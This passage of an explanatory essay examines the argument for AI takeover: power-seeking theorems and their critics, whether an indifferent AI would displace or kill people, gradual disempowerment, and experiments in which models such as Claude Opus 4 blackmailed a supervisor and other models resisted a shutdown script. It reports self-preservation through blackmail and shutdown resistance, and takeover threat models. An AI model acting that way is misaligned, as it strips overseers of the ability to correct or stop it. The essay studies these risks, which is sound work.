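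They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state s gives an agent, take a reward function and work out V\*(s), the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. Subtract the reward for s itself, since the agent is already there and has no control over it. Repeat this for many reward functions and take the average, then rescale it so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

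```
POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]
```

In the small case, where each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

These averages depend on which goals go into them. An agent whose only goal was to be off would have the most power, in this sense, in the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions, which they define by shuffling rewards among outcomes. Suppose the four outcomes have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them, and staying on is the better choice in the other 18. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any starting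 set of rewards, at least as many shuffles favour it as go against it.

The main results concern an agent choosing between two paths. If the possibilities down one path contain a copy of those down the other, with the states relabelled, then the path with more possibilities is optimal for most reward functions. This holds at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. Another theorem covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any given permanent state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which they can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

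The theorems assume that the agent can see the state it is in and acts perfectly, and neither is true of real agents. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but they only conjecture the claim that matters most for premise 3, that optimal agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power would disempower others. And in one of their examples, moving to a state with more power is not optimal for most reward functions.

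In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) dropped the assumption that agents act perfectly. He showed that similar tendencies appear in a wide range of decision procedures whose targets depend on adjustable settings, and that more of the settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake grows. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction goes well beyond the theorems, which cover abstract states and do not model the real world.

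### Tarsney's random agents

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on rewards arriving step by step, so he used decision trees. In a decision tree, an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in a final outcome. Tarsney's agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and always makes the choice with the highest expected utility.

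To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random and assumes only three things about the draw. It doesn't favour any outcome over another, it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, and it has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A 60 percent chance of approval and a 40 percent chance of rejection is one lottery. He makes "wider range" precise in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose between a position A and a less powerful position B:

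| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More often than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more, once the outcomes swap labels | At least as often as B |
| Permuted interiority | A extends B's range in every direction, once the outcomes swap labels | More often than B |

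Survival normally counts as a gain in power by inclusion, because a dead agent can't affect anything, whereas a living one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing and also has other options. Interiority is a stricter standard. Suppose the drug agent could give any outcome it chose a 60 percent chance, and more computing power would raise that to 80 percent. Any agent with goals would then want the computing power, and would accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it.

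Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because taking one path usually closes off others. The permuted versions help by ignoring which particular outcomes the agent can influence, but they support weaker predictions. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up a tree gives outcome 1 a chance of 1/2 and outcome 2 a chance of 1/3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, both of which make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1. Going down gives more power by permuted inclusion, but the extra option is useful only to an agent that prefers outcome 2, which would go down anyway. An agent that prefers outcome 1 will still go up, so the two choices are equally likely.

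His final proposition is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and a choice between two positions. The first position lets it rule out any one outcome it chooses and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

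The prediction is firmer when the power within reach is close to absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would therefore be tempted whatever its goals, unless it already expected things to go very well or the attempt had very serious drawbacks. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for nearly absolute power, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. The case for premise 3 therefore depends partly on premise 4, because an agent has more reason to attempt a power grab the more likely it is to succeed.

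An agent can have absolute power in this sense without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is roughly the situation of the drug agent and a regulator worried about liver damage.

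### How much power would an agent want?

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly accept that agents with many different goals would find some power useful, but they doubt that this comes close to showing that such agents would displace humanity.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires and asks which choices they favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list. Under his assumptions, if two acts are simply gambles over outcomes, random desires are equally likely to favour either. The 3/4 in the small case comes from the bias towards later choices, and it disappears if the later choice is left to chance. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. He also argues that disempowering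 people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with. For example, the drug agent couldn't get approval if the regulator no longer existed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and only this claim would support the fears about extinction or takeover. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

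The distinction is useful because Bostrom's definition moves from the weakest claim to the middle one in a single sentence. But an indifferent agent would lack Thorstad's reasons for leaving the bank alone. Much of his argument is an objection to premise 2. He thinks developers are unlikely to build anything so callous, and points out that an agent could be misaligned merely by placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

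Thorstad's example of the informal case for catastrophe is a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives. The refusal shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but it doesn't show that the model cared.

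Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related objection. Nation-states seek power, but they don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A little concern for people might be enough to restrain an AI too. How much is enough depends on what the AI could gain by disempowering them. Thorstad himself describes a form of misalignment he calls rapid swamping, in which an agent counts human disempowerment as bad but can gain so much of something else that the gain outweighs it. If the drug agent put some value on patients but placed no limit on the value of further approvals, enough approvals could outweigh the patients. The argument relies on complete indifference to people, but an agent with some concern for them could also cause trouble.

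Thorstad's objections to the theorems are harder to answer. He points out that proving agents avoid shutdown doesn't prove they would try to disempower anyone. At most, it explains why people might not be able to stop an agent that was already trying to do so.

He also objects to using the number of states to predict what an agent will do. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the small case still has its three other outcomes, 100 out of 103 random goals have their favourite outcome in Dreamland. By the theorems' logic, agents would tend to go there, and the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of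 states is not a good guide to what it would do.

This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer a probability about real agents from a count of possible goals. A more modest argument still works. The drug agent's goal is to get approvals, and it can't get any in Dreamland or in the shutdown state, no matter how many versions of either the developers build. But this argument depends on that agent's particular goal, so it doesn't support a claim about most goals.

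### Trained goals are not random draws

The central objection to the formal results is that developers don't draw an agent's goals at random, which was also an objection to the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real agents' goals would be anything close to random. Thorstad compares a trained agent to a person who has to choose between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he puts on these outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal. But adding these options doesn't make him any likelier to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

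In a theorem published in 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to take training into account. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains how it works. Training settles how the agent behaves in situations it has met, but many reward functions would produce that behaviour, and the theorem assumes they are all equally likely. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move to other unfamiliar states. Any reward function that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. It fits the training just as well, because neither state came up in training. With enough such states, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown becomes arbitrarily small.

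The argument's weak point is its assumption that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. In Thorstad's example, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended pet albino snake either, because it has learned something about theft. He is right that current models generalise in this way. They can also generalise wrongly, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. But even that agent pursued one simple goal that fitted its training, not one picked at random from all the goals that would have fitted.

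Theorems about reward functions may not describe trained agents, since an agent can pursue something other than its reward, as this one did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. A proof that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions shows which behaviour would score best, but training may not produce that behaviour.

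Defenders of premise 3 can reply that their argument doesn't need random goals. Omohundro's robot had an ordinary goal that its makers had chosen, winning at chess, and it caused trouble because no number of wins was enough. Developers want agents for jobs such as increasing sales or finding new drugs, which have no natural end either. If training gives an agent a distorted version of such a goal, the distorted goal will probably be open-ended too. "Get as many drugs approved as possible" is far from random, but more money, more time and more influence over the regulator would all help an agent achieve it.

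An agent could also come to want power for its own sake. In one scenario in Turner's thesis, staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions keep improving an agent's performance in training until it values them directly. This would be the key-collecting agent's mistake on a larger scale. Turner admits that the scenario is too specific to happen exactly as described.

The reply makes premise 3 more believable but narrows it from "almost any goal" to "open-ended goals that leave people out". Researchers have to study trained agents to find out whether training produces such goals. A company can train an agent to do open-ended work and also to stay within a budget and stop when asked. If the training succeeds, those limits are as much a part of the agent's goals as the work is.

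### Short and bounded goals

If open-ended goals are the problem, goals with limits should be safer, and the mathematics bears this out to some extent. Turner and colleagues point out that when γ is 0, an agent looks only at its next reward, so the number of options further ahead makes no difference to it. In the small case, suppose that an agent that stays on spends one step in a waiting state, with a random reward of its own, before it reaches the outcome it has chosen. With all rewards independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it prefers to stay on is

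```
1/2 + γ/4
```

This is 50 percent for an agent that cares only about the next step, and it approaches 75 percent as the agent comes closer to valuing the distant future as much as the present. Most plans for gaining power require sacrifices now and bring benefits later, so an agent with short-term goals should be even less likely to pursue them than this formula suggests. An agent that cares only about this week's laboratory results has no use for a factory that opens next year. It would still have a reason to avoid a shutdown on Tuesday if its results were due on Friday.

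A bounded goal is one the agent can fully achieve, such as getting one drug approved. Suppose the drug agent has a 95 percent chance of succeeding through honest work. It could instead try to take control of the regulator, which would guarantee approval if it worked and end the project if it failed. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. Now suppose the agent is just as indifferent to people but wants as many approvals as possible, and honest work would bring it only 1 percent of the approvals that control of the regulator would. It then has far less to lose relative to what it could gain, so the attempt makes sense at any chance of success above 1 percent.

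The agent with the bounded goal still has an incentive to take control. If doing so had no downside and were certain to work, this agent would do it too, because a 100 percent chance of approval is better than a 95 percent chance. Tarsney's result about interiority applies to this agent, as it does to any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. In Thorstad's example, there are two coins, and the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it because the longer game gives it time to collect both coins. An agent trained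 the new way chooses at random between the short and long games, then does as well as it can in the time it has.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents worse at their work. An agent that doesn't mind stopping early will often miss coins, and the loss grows with the number of coins a longer game would offer. But the loss arises because, in the example, the agent is left to extend its own time. A company that needs an agent to work on a drug project for ten years can keep it running that long even if the agent has no desire to continue.

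## Whether a powerful, indifferent AI would displace people

Suppose premises 1 to 4 are true. The drug agent is still indifferent to patients, it owns laboratories and data centres on several continents, and nobody can switch it off. Premise 5 is that agents like this would displace people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) observes that writers on AI takeover say a lot about how AI might gain power and much less about why people would then lose theirs.

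### Power to do things and power over people

One quick argument for premise 5 assumes the total amount of power is fixed, so whatever AI systems gain, people lose. Bales thinks this confuses two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if an AI has that power illegitimately, people have lost something. Power to do things is the capacity to act in many ways, and one party can gain it while others gain too. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients get years of life. The argument that agents would seek power as a means to their goals is about power to do things, so it doesn't follow that people would lose anything if the agents succeeded.

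Bales describes three losses that might follow. AI systems would dominate people if they controlled people's actions without any right to do so, as the drug agent would if it blackmailed the regulator's staff. They would incapacitate people by taking away what people need for a decent life, such as food, shelter and company. They would disenfranchise humanity if people no longer had any influence over civilisation's direction.

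People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People might live very well on Earth but have almost no say in what happens in the galaxy. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment.

### Rivals, resources and side effects

A powerful agent might want to control people for their labour, or to stop them interfering. Bales says that either motive requires the agent's abilities to be in a "Goldilocks zone". A weak agent can't control humanity, while a vastly superior one has machines that work better than people and little reason to fear human interference. If AI improves gradually, some system will presumably pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to have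 either motive.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that people would threaten even a vastly superior AI, because people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which could be a real rival to the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever while some tried to evade the surveillance. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that this matters for weak AIs but hardly at all for very powerful ones. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them.

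People also occupy land and use energy, and an agent can want both for itself even if nobody threatens it. A common objection is that Earth is tiny compared with everything else within reach, so an AI could mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could use both. It would tap any source that yields more energy than it takes to reach, and living things contain plenty of energy. The AI could also kill them without touching them, since Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

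People could also die as a by-product. Christiano finds it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would kill people by wrecking the climate than that an AI would kill them by enclosing the Sun. The drug agent's factories and data centres might heat the oceans even if none of its plans involved people.

The danger comes mainly from agents with what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which are open-ended and cover long periods and large scales. An agent that wanted one drug approved would usually need few resources, although Bales warns that a great many such agents could together strip the world of resources. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

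### Reasons to leave people alone

Optimists sometimes appeal to nature, where powerful and weak species often coexist. People keep bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and rarely think about plankton. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a nuisance, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. So we can't infer from an AI's ability alone which of these it would choose.

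People who only wanted timber have badly harmed many forest animals they had nothing against. Indifference is harmless when two species don't need the same things. An agent with a broadly scoped goal could use almost anything, including whatever people need to live.

An AI might also avoid force because it is risky. Bales points out that nations often trade for things they could try to seize, since war harms even the winner. People under attack would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among other AIs. If people had weapons that could survive a first strike, even a selfish AI might decide that the risk of trying to take Earth outweighed the gain.

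Current law may make conflict more likely. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law professor Peter Salib considers an AI that is its developer's property. If people caught it trying to copy itself to outside computers, the whole legal system would support switching it off. An AI that planned to escape would therefore have reason to disempower people as decisively as possible, and people who expected this would have reason to act first.

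Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides would have something to lose. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly proposed that developers train AIs to be very risk-averse and pay them for their work, and called for institutions that let people and AIs make credible contracts. A risk-averse agent might prefer a small guaranteed budget to a fair chance of controlling everything. But if it is indifferent to people, it will keep the bargain only while it has more to lose than to gain by breaking it.

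Other critics doubt that any AI would become powerful enough to have these choices, because intelligence is not the same as power. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that even a clever person needs things like fire, a forge and iron to kill a tiger. Commenters on Soares's post add that an AI would need money, energy, materials and robots. One of them thinks the first AI to try to wipe out humanity might lack the means.

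This is a good objection to stories in which a program takes over the world in a few days just by thinking. It is weaker when people have already given the agent resources, as the drug agent's company did when it provided a budget and access to laboratories. A more successful agent would probably receive more. Weaker AIs are not necessarily safer, either. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a less powerful AI would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing many people, and that failed takeovers could also kill many.

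### How much care would be enough

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like modern methods "would be a death sentence". Christiano thinks that if AI took over, the chance of billions of deaths would be closer to 50 percent than 99 percent. Much of their disagreement is about whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and whether that would be enough to save them.

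An AI that cared only slightly about people might still spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Christiano guesses that killing them would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year, and says most societies would willingly spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well.

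Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would still have to give up some energy to spare Earth. He calculates that leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would lose it 0.000000045 percent of the sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give. But a person who cared only slightly about strangers might refuse to give one $77 and still be unwilling to kill him for that amount.

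The effect of slight care also depends on how it enters the AI's goal. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources to divide between its own project, which gets a, and people, who get h. It could give people a weight of 0.01 in either of these ways:

```
value = a + 0.01h          gives a = 10,   h = 0
value = ln a + 0.01 ln h   gives a ≈ 9.9,  h ≈ 0.1
```

With the first goal, moving a unit from the project to people always loses 1 and gains 0.01, so the AI gives people nothing. It would still give them nothing if the weight on people were 0.99. The second goal uses natural logarithms, which make each extra unit worth less than the one before, so the AI gives people about 1 percent of the total. If the weight were one billionth, they would get about one billionth of the total, which Greenblatt estimates would be enough to keep them alive.

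The second goal favors people in one respect. Because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero, the AI treats leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad. If we replace ln h with ln(1 + h), which is zero when people get nothing, they get none of the 10 units. If the AI had 1,000 units, they would get about 9, because the project would then have so much that another unit would barely help it. So whether people get anything can also depend on how much the AI has.

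A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar point with fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of her pantry with apples. The commenter adds that even a billionth of what an AI could reach might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

A reader of Redwood Research's post imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using 8 million stars. It would therefore give up the solar system to spare them, but it would let them die if sparing them meant giving up a whole galaxy.

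Greenblatt replied that slight care means being willing to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources on people, however rich one becomes. He finds such care fairly natural, and says that even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics answer that this may be a peculiarity of human minds. Neither side has a trained superintelligence to examine, so it seems hard for either to be confident.

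Yudkowsky and Soares have another objection, which applies even if an AI does set something aside. They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI would have to care about people in just the right way. People who want to conserve nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might change them too. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to die. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

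They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions, since they don't expect an AI to care about people even this much. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the same website, gives the other half of their argument, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI would therefore keep people only if it wanted people in particular.

They argue more convincingly that people wouldn't flourish than that people wouldn't survive. In several of their examples, people are alive but badly off, or living under rules they have outgrown. Soares doesn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thinks such survival matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe, but many people would care a great deal whether their families lived.

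Even an AI that cared slightly about people might kill them while taking over. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die. Moving a few days faster makes almost no difference to what a civilisation can eventually reach, but when AIs are competing, it could decide which of them gets most of it. Soares expects less conflict of this kind because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

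Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward it for doing so. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing other AIs. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and would, on average, kill about half of all people.

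He calls these "low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. The result depends heavily on the 85 percent figure. The reader who devised the example with the stars puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. On that view, a takeover would probably lead to extinction.

### Whether people could earn their keep

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if they were useful. Economists use comparative advantage to explain how two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of either A or B in an hour, while a person can make 1 unit of A or 4 of B. Making a unit of A means giving up one unit of B for the AI but four for the person, so the person should make B. An hour of her work saves the AI 2 minutes and 24 seconds, which it can spend making something else.

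However, the person needs food, housing and land. Suppose the resources that support her for an hour could instead run the AI for a tenth of an hour, in which it would make 10 units. She makes 4 units in an hour, so the AI loses 6 units for every hour it supports her. If the AI became ten times as productive while her work and needs stayed the same, it could make 100 units with those resources, and she would still make 4.

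The theory of comparative advantage is correct, but it takes the worker's existence for granted. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theory covers how to divide tasks to get the most output, not what anyone gets paid. Even now, wages can be too low to live on. The post reports that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

If the person owns the resources that support her and the AI can't take them, it can only trade with her or ignore her. It will trade, because trading gains it 4 units and ignoring her gains it none. But if it can take her resources, it gains 10 units by taking them. Trade therefore protects people only if something else already protects their property. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reaches the same conclusion and gives an example in which rebelling would be worthwhile for an AI even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

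The same post explains why trade between nations is a poor guide. One nation is almost never better than another at everything, and most of a nation's value lies in its people and infrastructure. An invader would need time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. A far more capable AI might have better uses for both. This weakens Bales's comparison, but his point about the risk of retaliation still stands.

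Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* that extreme inequality doesn't necessarily rule out trade. Ants could do work that people might pay for, such as cleaning crevices and pipes. People can't yet turn an ant and its food into a better pipe cleaner, but Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to turn people into better trading partners, or into machines that work without payment. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that no longer do useful work are still around because some people like them.

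### Replacement without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI systems without those systems seizing it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that competition could cause this. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI agents could meet all three conditions, since companies make many kinds of agent, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful. Hendrycks expects this to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and put their own spread first, even if nobody wants those traits.

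A small advantage in copying would be enough for ruthless agents to outnumber careful ones. If 1 percent of agents were ruthless and multiplied 10 percent faster than the rest in each round of copying, they would make up about 54 percent of all agents after 50 rounds and over 99 percent after 100.

But companies decide which agents to copy. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild, and that breeders can select for obedience. They agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. Even with supervision, the ruthless agents would spread if buyers couldn't tell them from the careful ones, or could tell but wanted their drugs approved sooner.

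In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI even without ruthless agents. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to serve people.

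Displacement might begin with a drug company replacing its chemists with AI because its rivals have done so. Its wage bill falls, and more of its income goes to the owners of the machines. As more industries do the same, the government comes to rely on AI companies for most of its taxes, so it listens more to them and less to voters, much as some governments with large oil revenues can neglect their citizens. If AI also does the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they will refuse its orders.

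In this scenario, AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, and people depend on them to understand laws too complicated to follow unaided. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Voters who want to tax the AI companies get their information from those companies' products, and their government depends on the companies too. Eventually people might be unable to afford the land and energy they need, even though every AI did what its owner asked.

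This is a problem for premise 6 as well. A company could replace most of its staff with separate narrow tools for chemistry, accounts and regulatory paperwork, without using any general-purpose agent. The staff would lose their bargaining power even though none of these tools would seek power.

Some economists and economics writers doubt that people would lose their economic role so completely. In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. He argues that if computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people.

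This could work if people's needs didn't compete with the AI's for land and energy. *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a similar argument, but a critic responds that comparative advantage contributes nothing to it, and that it depends entirely on doubting that AI will become good enough and cheap enough.

In a 2025 paper on growth after AGI, the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. People wouldn't necessarily be poor, since total income could be enormous. But the model supports an important part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because people could be comfortable and still matter very little to the economy.

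People could also live on something other than wages. Pensioners live on savings or public money, and citizens could own shares in AI companies or vote to divide the profits. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the rights to own shares and vote might not last if companies and governments no longer needed the people who held them. That risk depends partly on how fast AI spreads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades, which would give voters time to act while they still had influence.

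The argument gives a good reason to expect people to lose bargaining power if AI takes over most work. It is less convincing as a case that they would end up destitute or extinct, since democracies already support many people who produce nothing. That outcome would require voters to lose their influence over government before they used it to protect themselves.

### Those who welcome successors

Some people think humanity should accept being replaced. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view.

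On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable: humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allows that the successors might be enhanced humans instead of AIs, and says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and fear them.

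Sutton's last step resembles premise 4, so the objection that intelligence isn't power applies to his argument too. Even if succession were inevitable, it wouldn't necessarily be good. Parents are usually glad to be outlived by their children because they expect the children to have lives worth living. An indifferent superintelligence might instead fill the galaxy with paperclips, or with drug approvals that benefit no patients.

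Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, that they have "broad cosmopolitan values" and care about beings other than humans, but don't expect AIs to fulfil those values. They could therefore welcome some non-human successors and still oppose the ones they think developers are likely to create.

According to Bales, if AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence over a shared society. But he points out that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society.

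## What AI agents have done against instructions

Much of the case for premises 2 and 3 rests on theorems, small video games and imagined agents like the one told to bring a drug to market. Since 2025, evidence has also accumulated about what language-model agents do when following an instruction would keep them from finishing a task. Some of it comes from scenarios that researchers staged, and some from a real break-in in July 2026.

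Agents can go against their instructions for different reasons that look the same from the outside. An agent might have no regard for the people it affects, which would support premise 2. It might be gathering access or resources because they are useful, which would support premise 3. Or it might just be trying to finish its task, without having understood the limits on what it was allowed to do.

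### Blackmail in a made-up office

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in versions of this scene. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 percent of runs. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it.

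This looks like instrumental convergence, since an agent can't reach its goal once it is shut off. But in some of the runs that Anthropic described when it released the model, the emails said that Claude's replacement would share its values and be more capable, and Claude still resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of those runs. That doesn't fit the explanation, because an agent that only wanted to see its goals achieved should have accepted such a successor.

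Perhaps Claude valued its own survival for its own sake, or perhaps it was completing a story. The emails mentioned both an affair and a shutdown, as a novelist might arrange so that a character could use one to prevent the other, and Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options. But another of Anthropic's findings makes the story explanation less likely. Claude blackmailed the supervisor in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that this was a test. A model that was only playing a part would have no obvious reason to stop once it recognized the test. However, Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

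### A maths quiz with an off switch

Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, tested whether models would resist being shut down. In the version that Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to switch them off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

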